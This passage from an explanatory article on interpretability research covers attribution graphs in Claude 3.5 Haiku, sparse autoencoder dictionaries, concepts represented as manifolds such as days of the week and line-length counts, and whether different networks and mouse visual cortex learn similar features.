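Here g is the gradient, which measures how the difference between the two tokens' scores changes with a small change in each entry of the activation vector. Across this sentence and one other, attribution correlated with the measured effects of removal at about 0.8, compared with 0.12 for activation strength. A given latent has more effect when it is more active, but the most active latents in a sentence are not necessarily the ones that produce the answer.

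As a check, the researchers asked the model for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers latents still had large effects, but the California and Los Angeles latents no longer did. The researchers call the Bryant example somewhat cherry-picked. For some other prompts, the latents with the largest effects related only to the input or the output, not to any intermediate step.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

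Studying one layer can show that an intermediate concept is present, but not how the model gets from one concept to the next. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In their simplest example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

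*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, which uses a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent in the transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with these predictions gives a replacement model whose parts researchers can label. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million latents.

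In a smaller test model with 18 layers, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's only about half the time, on tokens that the original predicted correctly but without great confidence. When the researchers study a particular sentence, they therefore add back the difference between the two models as error terms, which they can't interpret. They also keep the original model's attention patterns fixed. These corrections guarantee that the result reproduces the original's output exactly on that sentence, so the match isn't evidence that both work in the same way.

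With attention fixed, each latent's input is the sum of contributions from earlier latents, error terms and the tokens. Each earlier latent contributes its strength multiplied by a weight, as in the attribution for curve neuron 379.

A program removes the least important of these contributions, and an attribution graph shows the rest as arrows. Researchers then group latents with similar meanings by hand.

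In the Dallas graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas. Latents for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals. Both paths lead to latents that promote "Austin". Another path runs from the Dallas latents towards "Austin" without passing through the Texas latents.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a latent for saying "Austin" activates only if its total input is above 4. It receives 3 from Texas, 2 from "say a capital" and 1 directly from Dallas, so the total is 6 and it activates. Without Texas, the total is 3 and it does not activate, even though the direct input from Dallas remains. The model can therefore have a memorized link from Dallas to Austin and still depend on the intermediate step through Texas.

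The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's predictions on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but hardly affected the "say a capital" latents, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" latents had little effect on the Texas latents. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" latents, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

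For the swap experiment, the researchers gave the model the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the latents for California. When they went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps with places that aren't US states sometimes worked too, but needed stronger activation.

The swap is better evidence than the Golden Gate experiment because the injected concept and the answer are different. The model combined California with the request for a capital, which was still in the sentence, when it might have just talked about California. A memorized link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't explain this by itself. The experiment doesn't show how much that link normally contributes, and the researchers again had to choose how strongly to inject the concept.

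They acknowledge that such examples are selective. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The graphs show what information moves between tokens, but not why attention moved it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to explain attention patterns.

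### Latents for other models

Gao and colleagues trained their autoencoder with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, using a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. To measure how much of the model's ability it captured, they ran GPT-4 with the reconstructions in place of the real activation vectors. Predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The autoencoder scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares this damage with that of setting the whole residual stream to zero. However, zeroing the stream damages the model so badly that even a bad reconstruction gets a high score.

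Open collections of latents let outside researchers repeat experiments on the internal activations of models whose weights anyone can download, which they can't do for Claude or GPT-4. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 dictionaries for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with two sizes of dictionary for each of four places in each of 32 layers. They also compared the main collections up to 2024, including Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection for its Gemma 2 models.

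| Model | Layers covered | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Middle layer | 1, 4 and 34 million |
| GPT-4 | One late layer | 128,000, 1 million and 16 million |
| Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) | Every layer | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | Every layer | 32,000 and 128,000 |

The open dictionaries are much smaller. If the frequency rule for Claude 3 Sonnet also holds for them, they should miss more of the rare concepts. Anyone can browse many of them on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. GPT-4o mini automatically labeled one latent from Llama 3.1 "references to London and its related entities". Such labels are subject to the naming problem, and usually nobody has checked the weak activations.

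*The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, by Deng and Jin, uses Gemma Scope 2, a successor to Gemma Scope, to study which latents activate together in two small Gemma 3 models, with 16,384 latents for each MLP layer. Several groups have also built their own tools for attribution graphs and applied them to Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. According to Neuronpedia, these groups reproduced many of the original findings.

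Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku selects possible rhymes before writing a line of poetry, though this may depend on the model. When it wrote the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. In a test on 25 poems, activating a latent for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. However, the researchers found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) re-examines the result on open models, and notes that the original work doesn't give the steering strength as a number, which makes the experiment harder to repeat exactly.

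*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a different mechanism in open models. These models do little planning when they begin the second line. Around halfway through, latents that represent being near the end of a line of verse activate. They direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the model retrieves the sound it must rhyme with.

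## When a concept fills a circle or a surface instead of a single direction

A latent for Texas has one direction, and its activation measures how strongly the model is representing Texas. A curve's orientation is harder to describe this way because it can take any value around a full circle. In *Curve detectors*, ten neurons each cover part of the circle, and Gorton's latents fill gaps between them. This list has no natural end, since one could always look for another detector halfway between two neighbours.

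In June 2026, Fel and colleagues returned to InceptionV1's curves with a method that groups directions into blocks. One block of 16 directions stayed active for every orientation, and the strengths of the directions within it changed smoothly as the curve rotated. They concluded that the neurons and latents show a single continuous structure only in fragments. Researchers call such a structure a manifold, a smooth curved set of points, such as a circle, along which the variants of a concept lie.

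### Choosing blocks instead of directions

An ordinary sparse autoencoder assumes that an activation vector is a sum of a few directions. Fel and colleagues assume instead that it is a sum of points from a few low-dimensional regions:

x ≈ m₁ + m₂ + …

Each m is a point on one concept's manifold. To describe x, a method has to identify which concepts are present and where each one lies on its manifold. Only the set of concepts present should be sparse. A patch of a photograph contains few of the concepts a network represents, but there is no reason to describe a curve at 40 degrees with fewer coordinates than a curve at 90 degrees.

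Their main version works as follows:

1. It takes the dot product of x with every direction in a block. The directions within a block are perpendicular to one another.
2. It calculates the block's length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared results.
3. It keeps the k longest blocks and sets the rest to zero.
4. It multiplies the remaining numbers by their directions and adds them up to rebuild x.

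For example, suppose a layer has four neurons and k is 1. Block A consists of the first two neurons and block B of the last two. If x is (0.6, 0.8, 0.1, 0), the lengths are 1 for A and 0.1 for B, so the method keeps A. A's length shows that the concept is present, and the values 0.6 and 0.8 give its position on the circle, an angle of 53 degrees. The opposite point, (−0.6, −0.8), has the same length and activates the same block. An ordinary latent could not cover both points, because its strength can't be negative after ReLU.

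Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data made by adding up circles, spheres and other known shapes. On average, the matching block explained between 93% and 97% of the variance in a shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for an ordinary top-k autoencoder. The data had exactly the structure the block method assumes, so this test shows that the method works when the assumption is true, but it can't show whether the assumption is true of InceptionV1.

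### Three harmonics in the curve block

A circle needs only two dimensions, so the researchers examined how the block uses its other 14. They drew curves at every orientation θ, recorded the block's contribution to the activation vector, and split it into harmonics. The first harmonic varies with cos θ and sin θ, the second with cos 2θ and sin 2θ, and so on. The first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

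The second harmonic can't tell a curve from the same curve turned by 180 degrees, because

cos 2(θ + 180°) = cos(2θ + 360°) = cos 2θ

and the same is true of the sine. A curve at 30 degrees and one at 210 degrees are both at (0.5, 0.87) in the second harmonic's plane. In the first harmonic's plane they are at opposite points, (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5). The third harmonic repeats in the same way after 120 degrees.

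A neuron that reads only the second harmonic will therefore respond equally to a curve and to the same curve rotated 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues use this to explain why some families in InceptionV1 repeat after 180 degrees instead of 360. The symmetry is consistent with their explanation, but tracing the weights into those neurons would test it more directly. For straight lines, the symmetry of the image is enough to explain the repetition, because a line looks the same after a 180-degree rotation.

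Any response to a rotating curve can be written as a sum of harmonics, so some variance in the second and third harmonics might not be meaningful. The researchers tested this by keeping the first harmonic of the block's input and replacing the rest with random noise of equal total strength. The second and third harmonics then each held only 0.04% of the variance, so noise can't explain the original result.

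But the original neurons could explain it. A narrow tuning curve always contains higher harmonics. The function cos θ stays positive up to 90 degrees from its peak, while cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ falls to zero at 45 degrees and then stays below 0.06 until near the next peak. Ten neurons with narrow, overlapping tuning curves would therefore produce variance in the second and third harmonics too. Conversely, a neuron that adds up the block's harmonics can have a narrow tuning curve. The two descriptions are compatible, and we can't tell from the harmonics alone which is more basic.

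Treating the ten neurons as one block is a shorter way to describe what the layer represents about curves, but the network still computes with the individual neurons, since the next layer's circle detectors take input from each one separately.

### Why a sparse autoencoder cuts a circle into pieces

The sparsity penalty explains much of the fragmentation, because it is lowest when a single latent points straight at the activation vector. For a point at distance 1 from the centre of a circle, the total strength is then 1. If the latents are evenly spaced around the circle, the worst case is a point halfway between two neighbours, where the total is

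1 / cos(half the angle between neighbours)

| Latents around the circle | Angle between neighbours | Largest total strength |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.41 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.08 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.01 |

Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle. The latents divided the circle into arcs, which researchers call tiling. Two dimensions are enough to describe a circle, but each extra latent lowers the penalty a little, and the loss continued to fall until there were dozens of latents.

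Tiling uses latents that could have represented something else. An autoencoder places each new latent where it reduces the total loss most, so it may keep dividing a common manifold while rarer concepts get none. In one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, the most common feature was a manifold whose loss fell slowly as latents were added, and all the other features were single directions. An autoencoder with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features. In such a case, the number of latents is a poor guide to the number of concepts.

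The researchers don't know whether real autoencoders behave like this. When the artificial points varied in their distance from the centre as well as their angle, the latents stopped tiling and adding more soon stopped helping. If manifolds in real networks also vary in this way, the waste may be small.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of autoencoder on a middle layer of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They examined concepts with a natural order or range, including days, years, temperatures and colours. In principle, an autoencoder could capture a manifold with a small, fixed group of latents, one for each dimension of the space that contains the manifold, or it could shatter the manifold by giving each region its own latent.

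The autoencoders did something in between, which the researchers call dilution. Many partly redundant latents covered each manifold, and reconstructing it well took far more latents than the manifold had dimensions. To represent calendar years, most autoencoders learned some latents that responded to the last digit and others that carried information about the decade. Someone who found a last-digit latent might name it "years ending in 7" and miss that it belongs to a larger structure.

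Bhalla and colleagues point out that an accurate reconstruction must preserve the shape of the manifold, so the autoencoder's latents together still contain that structure despite dilution. But dilution makes individual latents harder to interpret and to steer with, because pushing along one direction soon leaves the curved region where activation vectors normally lie.

To recover the groups, the researchers compared several measures of which latents belong together. For colours, days and temperatures, the similarity of the latents' directions failed to separate the groups. Statistics on which latents tend to be active together, or tend not to be, worked better. When the researchers applied these statistics to the whole dictionary, they also found a manifold that nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Because they found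 it without labels, it is some evidence that such structures are not limited to those people think to check for, such as calendars and colour wheels.

### Counting the bits

Fel and colleagues compared a block with a collection of latents by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation vector to someone who has the dictionary. They used this measure because a block can look tidier without being a better description.

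Suppose that a dictionary has 100 blocks of four directions and that two blocks are active. There are 4,950 ways to choose 2 blocks out of 100, so naming the active pair takes

log₂ 4,950 ≈ 12.3 bits

In an ordinary dictionary with the same 400 directions, the eight active ones have to be identified individually. There are about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 8 directions from 400, so identifying them takes 53.8 bits. Both descriptions also need eight strengths, so the block description is about 41 bits shorter.

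This example favours blocks by assuming that the ordinary dictionary also needs eight active directions. If the dictionary has tiled each manifold, two neighbouring latents per concept may be enough. Naming 4 directions out of 400 takes about 30 bits, compared with 12.3 for naming the blocks, but the ordinary dictionary then sends only four strengths instead of eight. Which description is shorter depends on the activation vectors.

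The researchers measured description length on DINOv3, a recent vision model trained without labels. They added up the bits needed to name the blocks, send the strengths, correct the remaining error and send the dictionary, with the bits for the dictionary spread over all the data. They allowed an error of 20% of the variance, because coarsening the activation vectors by that much hardly affected how well they worked for classifying or segmenting images. With their main version of the method, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity level they tried. The best block size was between two and four.

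The advantage was less clear in another version that doesn't require the directions in a block to be perpendicular. Its best block size was between one and three, so single directions sometimes did as well or better. The researchers warn that the minimum is shallow, and they trust the general trend more than any particular block size.

Most of the variation in a typical DINOv3 concept also seems to lie in two to four dimensions, although the concept may use more. The researchers allowed blocks of up to 16 dimensions and calculated the stable rank, which compares a block's total variation with the variation along its strongest direction. It is 1 if all the variation lies along one line and 16 if the variation is equal in all 16 directions. The average levelled off at around three. However, stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions. Measured by effective rank, which the researchers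 also report, blocks of 16 used about 60 to 66% of their dimensions, or roughly ten.

Some of DINOv3's blocks correspond to properties of a scene that can be checked independently. Researchers rendered twelve 3D models, including a rabbit and a teapot, while moving a simulated sun around them. One block's length followed the amount of light on the object at every height of the sun, and another block tracked the amount of shadow. Both responded the same way regardless of the object.

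The researchers describe these analyses, like those on InceptionV1, as purely statistical. They intervened only in SDXL, an image generator. In one example, they asked it for a picture of a pretzel and set the pretzel block to different points on its manifold as it generated the image. Nearby points produced similar pictures. This shows that the blocks can affect an image generator's output, but it doesn't show that InceptionV1 uses its curve block.

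### Days and months on a circle

Studies of language models include more interventions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that can't be reduced to single directions. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if rotating and shifting it can separate it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude would be an example of the first, and a separate direction for each breed of dog an example of the second. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other and are usually both active.

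To search for such features, they grouped an autoencoder's latents by the similarity of their directions, then rebuilt the activation vectors using one group at a time. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the vectors rebuilt from one group showed the seven days of the week in order around a circle. Two other groups produced circles for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. These three groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 by how irreducible they were. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a more recent open model.

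The researchers then gave models questions such as which day is two days from Monday. The table shows how many they answered correctly.

| Model | Days (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing a day at random would give seven correct answers out of 49, so GPT-2 has the circle but can't use it for this task. Finding a circle in a model therefore isn't enough to tell what the model does with it.

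To test whether the two larger models use the circle, Engels and colleagues changed the day while the model was reading the question. They trained a small linear map to find the plane in which day number α lies at

(cos(360° × α/7), sin(360° × α/7))

They then moved the activation vector to another day's point in that plane and replaced the part of the vector outside the plane with its average over all the questions. Only the circle then carried information about which day the question was about. In early layers, this change shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the entire activation vector. When they tried points elsewhere in the plane, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

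The plane found through the autoencoder worked almost as well as one fitted directly to the questions, and it transferred better between layers. A plane fitted directly to layer 8 of Mistral had no useful effect in layer 6, whereas the autoencoder's plane from layer 8 still had one. This suggests that the autoencoder's plane captures something more general than a pattern in one set of questions.

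The experiment changes only the starting day, so it doesn't test whether the model adds two days by rotating the circle by two sevenths of a turn. According to *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026), Feucht and colleagues later found that models can represent cyclic concepts on a circle without using the circle for the calculation.

### A ring or seven points?

A circle of days could be a continuous scale, with Monday evening between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early" moved a day's point slightly towards the previous day and "very late" towards the next. But their plots mostly showed seven clusters with nothing in between.

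Gupta and colleagues tested the idea in Llama 3.1 8B. In layer 2, they moved the activation vector around the ring at constant speed. The model's output hardly changed near each day's position on the ring, then changed quickly between one day and the next. The same movement in layer 28, close to the output, produced smooth changes. They argue that earlier reports of smooth steering came from intervening in late layers, where changing the activation vector almost directly changes the scores for the next token.

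They also looked for something that the arcs between days might represent, such as the time of day. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, but clock times moved a day's point by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases about the weather moved it about as much. Steering halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but not on the ring.

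Uncertainty about the day didn't fill the arcs either. When a sentence placed a flight "usually" on one day and "sometimes" on another, the point moved towards the centre of the ring and stayed close to the line for one of the two days. In ordinary web text, points for the same day seemed at first to scatter widely. The researchers replaced the day in each passage with each of the other six in turn, and found that the preceding words had mostly shifted all seven points together. Removing this shift revealed seven separate clusters.

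These results suggest that a language model represents the days as seven states arranged in a circle. If so, one latent per day is a reasonable description, and the circle reflects how the days are related. Gupta and colleagues cite work showing that correlations in data can produce circular arrangements, so the order of the days may be a by-product of the training text. They also note that low sensitivity to small changes may not mark the states a model really uses, and that days are discrete to begin with, so a concept such as colour might behave differently.

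*Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* examines a continuous quantity. A language model read 500 numbers drawn from a random distribution, and its activation vectors reflected its estimates of the distribution's two parameters. Varying one parameter moved these vectors along a curve in activation space, and varying the other moved them along a second curve, roughly perpendicular to the first.

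### Counting characters in a line

The clearest case of a model using a curved representation comes from line breaking. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, so a model that predicts the next token also has to predict when a line will end. Its only input is a sequence of tokens of varying length, with no image of the page. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one of the paper's examples, lines hold 50 characters and the current one has 42. The word "tin" still fits, but "aluminum" doesn't, so the model has to start a new line first.

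The researchers found ten latents that respond to the number of characters so far. Like the curve neurons, each covers part of a continuous quantity, such as counts from 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The ranges overlap and grow wider at higher counts. The average activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The ten latents lie along this curve, and blending two or three neighbours reproduces the points between them quite closely.

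Removing the six dimensions that contain the curve greatly increased the model's prediction error where the next token was a line break, and hardly affected it elsewhere. The researchers also changed the model's count directly, by subtracting the average vector for the true count and adding the average vector for a different count. This changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum", even when they altered only those six dimensions.

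The researchers could predict the count very accurately from a single direction, using a weighted sum of the activations (R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect). They give two reasons why the model needs more than one direction. The first is resolution. Along a straight line, 150 counts must either crowd together or stretch so far that the last vector is much longer than the first, and the model's normalization steps would undo much of that difference. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors stay about the same length.

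The second reason concerns how the model compares the count with the width of the line. Attention compares two vectors by their dot product. If the count c and the width w were each a single number, the result would be proportional to c × w, which grows with both and doesn't peak when they match. For points at angles a and b on a circle of radius 1, the dot product is

cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b)

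which is highest when the angles are equal. If the model first rotates one of the points slightly, the peak comes when the count is a few characters below the width.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads (separately weighted parts of an attention layer) that do something very similar with the six-dimensional curve. Each head rotates the count by a different amount, so each is most sensitive at a different distance from the end of the line. One head alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but the summed outputs of several heads distinguish the two. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular sets of dimensions, so a single linear threshold is enough to separate words that fit from words that don't.

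This is stronger evidence than the circle of days because the model performs an operation on the curve that it couldn't perform on a single direction. Neighbouring counts also blend together, with a typical error of about five characters in early layers, whereas the days form separate clusters. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applied the same approach to open models and again found latents with hill-shaped tuning curves for position in the line. It also reports that automatic labels for these latents often fail to identify their role in counting.

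### What remains of the single-direction view

The single-direction view combines two claims, that each feature has one direction and that an activation vector is a sum of a few features. Engels and colleagues dispute only the first. Their circular features lie in flat planes and are added to the rest of the activation vector like any other feature, and they accept that in this sense the circles are still linear. The block model of Fel and colleagues also keeps the sum, and in it a single direction is a block with one dimension.

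Concepts represented by a single direction may be very common. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable features with several dimensions, and they couldn't tell whether other such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, or were missed by their method. For a concept without a natural range of values, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, there may be nothing to represent except how strongly it is present. Fel and colleagues suspect that their blocks would suit language and video poorly, and expect those to need units of some other shape.

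The best practical defence of latents comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who treat the ten counting latents and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing. They first tried to study line breaking without latents and made little progress, because they were testing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They learned from the latents which quantities to look for. They could describe the curve only after that, and they could do it because character counts are easy to measure. Describing the curve is much harder for a concept that nobody knows how to put on a scale.

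They object to using latents alone because of what they call a complexity tax. Ten latents for the count, more for the width and more for the distance between them produce a large number of tangled connections, whereas the curve needs only a rotation. The description in terms of latents is correct, but someone who had only that description could list every connection and still not notice that the model is comparing two lengths.

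## Whether different networks, and brains, learn the same features

Open language models have latents for position in a line much like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and AlexNet has curve detectors much like those in InceptionV1. The universality hypothesis is that such similarities are the norm. Olah and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as the last of three speculative claims about neural networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They modelled their claims on three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. They also admitted that their evidence was anecdotal.

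If the hypothesis is true in its strongest form, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features and look for its entries in each new network. If it is mostly false, they would have to focus on a few important models and hope they stop changing every year.

### Three claims of different strength

The claim that two networks learn the same feature can mean at least three things. The weakest is that a unit in one network tends to be active on the same inputs as a unit in the other. A stronger claim is that both units respond to the same property. The strongest is that both networks also compute that property in the same way, using similar earlier features and a similar pattern of weights.

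Features in two networks can correlate strongly even though they detect different things. Suppose that 100 photographs out of 1,000 show a dog and another 20 show fur but no dog. One network has a perfect dog detector and the other has a perfect fur detector, each either on or off. The correlation between the detectors is 0.90. To tell them apart, researchers need inputs that separate dogs from fur. To show that the circuits match as well, they need to find corresponding features in several layers of both networks and compare the weights that connect those features within each network.

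*What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models for computer code, argues that most research wrongly treats universality as a single yes-or-no question, when its parts can have different answers.

### Curve and high-low frequency detectors in other networks

Researchers widely accept that vision networks trained on natural images learn Gabor filters in their first layer. There is less evidence that different networks learn the same features in later layers. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 that look like InceptionV1's, but they had not yet done the detailed comparison needed to show that the features are the same.

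*High-Low Frequency Detectors* gives more evidence that different networks learn the detectors it describes. They appear about 33% of the way through the layers of InceptionV1 and InceptionV4, and about 29% of the way through those of AlexNet and ResNetV2-50. In each network, the detectors are individual neurons that together cover all orientations.

The article also compares circuits. The researchers factorized the weights into the detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, as they had done for InceptionV1. In each network, one factor responded to fine texture and the other to smooth texture, and the two had nearly opposite weights at each position. The factorization was set to produce two factors, but it did not require them to have these meanings or opposite weights. The result therefore supports the claim that the networks share a circuit, at least in outline, although the researchers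 identified the factors in the other networks from visualizations alone.

Most of these networks were trained on ImageNet. In a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places, the researchers found only candidates for the detectors, covering three directions. They expect networks trained on most practical datasets to learn the feature, but accept that someone could construct an artificial dataset that wouldn't produce it. Photographs of both objects and places often have blurred backgrounds, so switching between these datasets is a fairly mild test.

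### A similar detector in mice

Olah and colleagues suggested a harder test. If researchers found a feature in artificial networks that was unknown in biology, and biologists then found it in brains, that would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Curve detectors couldn't be used for this test because neuroscientists already believed brains have them. Some neuroscientists told the team that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

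Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, report a partial match. They weren't looking for this feature in particular. They wanted to know how much an image can change while still exciting a given neuron in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Their method, called an inception loop, takes two days:

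1. On the first day, they showed an awake mouse 5,100 photographs from ImageNet for half a second each. A microscope recorded thousands of neurons, which carried a protein that glows when they are active.
2. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. With this model, they synthesized the image that should excite a neuron most. They then synthesized 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible but kept the predicted response at 85% or more of the maximum.
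3. On the second day, they showed the synthesized images to the same mouse and recorded the same neurons.

The second step closely resembles feature visualization with a reward for diversity, applied to a model of the mouse's neurons. The third step checks the pictures against the real neurons. Across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, the median correlation between the model's predictions and the recordings was 0.71 after correction for noise.

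In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images evoked on average 75% of the response to the best single image, which is strong but somewhat below the model's prediction. As a control, the researchers altered the best image in random directions, keeping it closer to the original than any of the varied images. These controls evoked only 55% as much activity as the varied images, so the model had correctly predicted which changes a neuron tolerates.

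For many neurons, the receptive field, the region of the image that affects the neuron, had two parts in these images. One part contained the same pattern in every image, and the other contained different pieces of a single texture. To test this description, the researchers built new images from the fixed pattern and random pieces of the texture. They also tested images with texture filling the whole field, and images with one part or the other blanked out.

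| Finding | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the two-part images, compared with the varied images | 86% | Recorded in mice |
| Response when texture fills the whole field, compared with the varied images | 31% | Recorded in mice |
| Response to the best image with the fixed part blanked out | 74% | Recorded in mice |
| Response to the best image with the variable part blanked out | 33% | Recorded in mice |
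| Neurons whose variable part prefers finer detail | 77% | Model only |
| Neurons that prefer a boundary to uniform stripes | 99% | Model only |

The recordings therefore support the two-part structure well. But the link to high-low frequency detectors depends on the difference in detail between the parts, and the researchers studied that difference only in the model. They measured the images synthesized for 1,200 neurons from six mice. About 77% had finer detail in the variable part, and about 5% in the fixed part.

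They also gave the model more than a million crops from photographs of birds, in which people had marked the outline of each bird. In the crops that most excited a neuron, the bird's outline tended to match the division between the neuron's two parts. The researchers then replaced the birds and backgrounds with stripes. For 39% of the neurons, the strongest response came from a crop with a boundary where only the fineness of the stripes changed. For 22%, only the angle changed, and for 38% both did. Simulated simple cells, a textbook model of neurons in this area, mostly responded best to uniform stripes.

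Ding and colleagues write that the two-part structure "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors and suggest that brains and artificial networks may share this way of finding boundaries. But the features aren't identical. InceptionV1's detectors respond to generic fine texture on one side and generic smooth texture on the other, while the mouse neurons respond best to a specific pattern in the fixed part and a specific texture in the variable part. The response fell to 74% when the researchers substituted textures that suited other neurons, and to 55% when they put random pieces of photographs in the fixed part. Many of the neurons also respond to changes of angle, which isn't part of the definition of a high-low frequency detector.

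The researchers also examined 706 connected pairs of neurons in a separate dataset, and found that the receiving neurons tolerated more variation than the neurons that sent them input. This fits the general idea that the visual system builds complex features from simpler ones, but it doesn't show that mice share InceptionV1's circuit, in which neurons combine one input for fine texture with another for smooth texture.

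Because the model of the mouse is itself a convolutional network, it might also impose its own features on the images. The researchers obtained similar images with a different network design, and the recordings confirm that the images excite the real neurons. Neither check covers the experiments with birds and stripes. Showing the striped images to mice would test the resemblance more directly.

### Matching latents between language models

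Researchers comparing language models usually begin with the weakest claim, that the models' features have correlated activity. They run two models on the same text and look for pairs of latents that are active on the same tokens. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison between Pythia-160M, a transformer, and a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. Mamba has no attention layers and instead carries information forward in a state that it updates at each token.

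The researchers trained autoencoders on every layer of Pythia and Mamba, with 24,576 latents per layer. For each Pythia latent, they searched all of Mamba's latents for the one with the highest correlation over a million tokens. They also made two easier comparisons, one with a second copy of Pythia trained from a different random start and one with a second set of autoencoders for the original Pythia.

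| Comparison with Pythia's latents | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Second set of autoencoders, same model | 0.81 |
| Pythia with a different random start | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Individual neurons in Mamba and Pythia showed almost no similarity. The average similarity between autoencoder latents was only 0.02 lower when the architecture changed than when only the random initialization changed. Even two sets of autoencoders trained on the same model don't match perfectly, so much of the gap from a perfect score of 1 isn't due to architecture. However, Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so it offered twice as many candidate matches, which may have raised its score slightly.

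The matches also occurred at similar relative depths. For example, a latent from layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers was most likely to match one from around layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

The best matches were mostly simple latents that respond to one token, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. More complex latents usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. A correlation in this range could come from two latents for the same theme that differ in which examples activate them most, or from latents for two related themes. Bricken and colleagues found many single-token latents even in a model with shuffled weights, so the closest matches may reflect the text more than what the two models learned.

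In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested whether latents that match across models are also arranged similarly within each model. Two models can use different coordinates and still arrange their latents in the same shape, just as a triangle keeps its shape when rotated. The researchers paired latents by their activations, then compared the directions of the paired latents. For their main measure, they found combinations of coordinates in each model that vary together across the pairs, and averaged the correlations.

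The middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, had a similarity score of 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairing. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between latents, gave 0.195, against 0.0004 for random pairing. Both scores are far above chance, but the distances agree only loosely.

These scores describe only the pairs of latents that remained after filtering, usually about 20%. The researchers removed pairs that responded to punctuation or blank space, pairs with no word in common among their strongest tokens, and cases where several latents shared one partner. They conclude that the models learn "weakly universal" features, meaning similar functions in a similar arrangement, but they don't claim that every latent has a counterpart.

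The researchers also compared a trained Pythia model with a copy that had random weights. The similarity was very low, so patterns in the text alone don't seem to explain the main result. But only about 1% of pairs survived the selection, and only 2 to 4% did even when the researchers compared trained models using their own autoencoders, which had seen much less text than the public ones.

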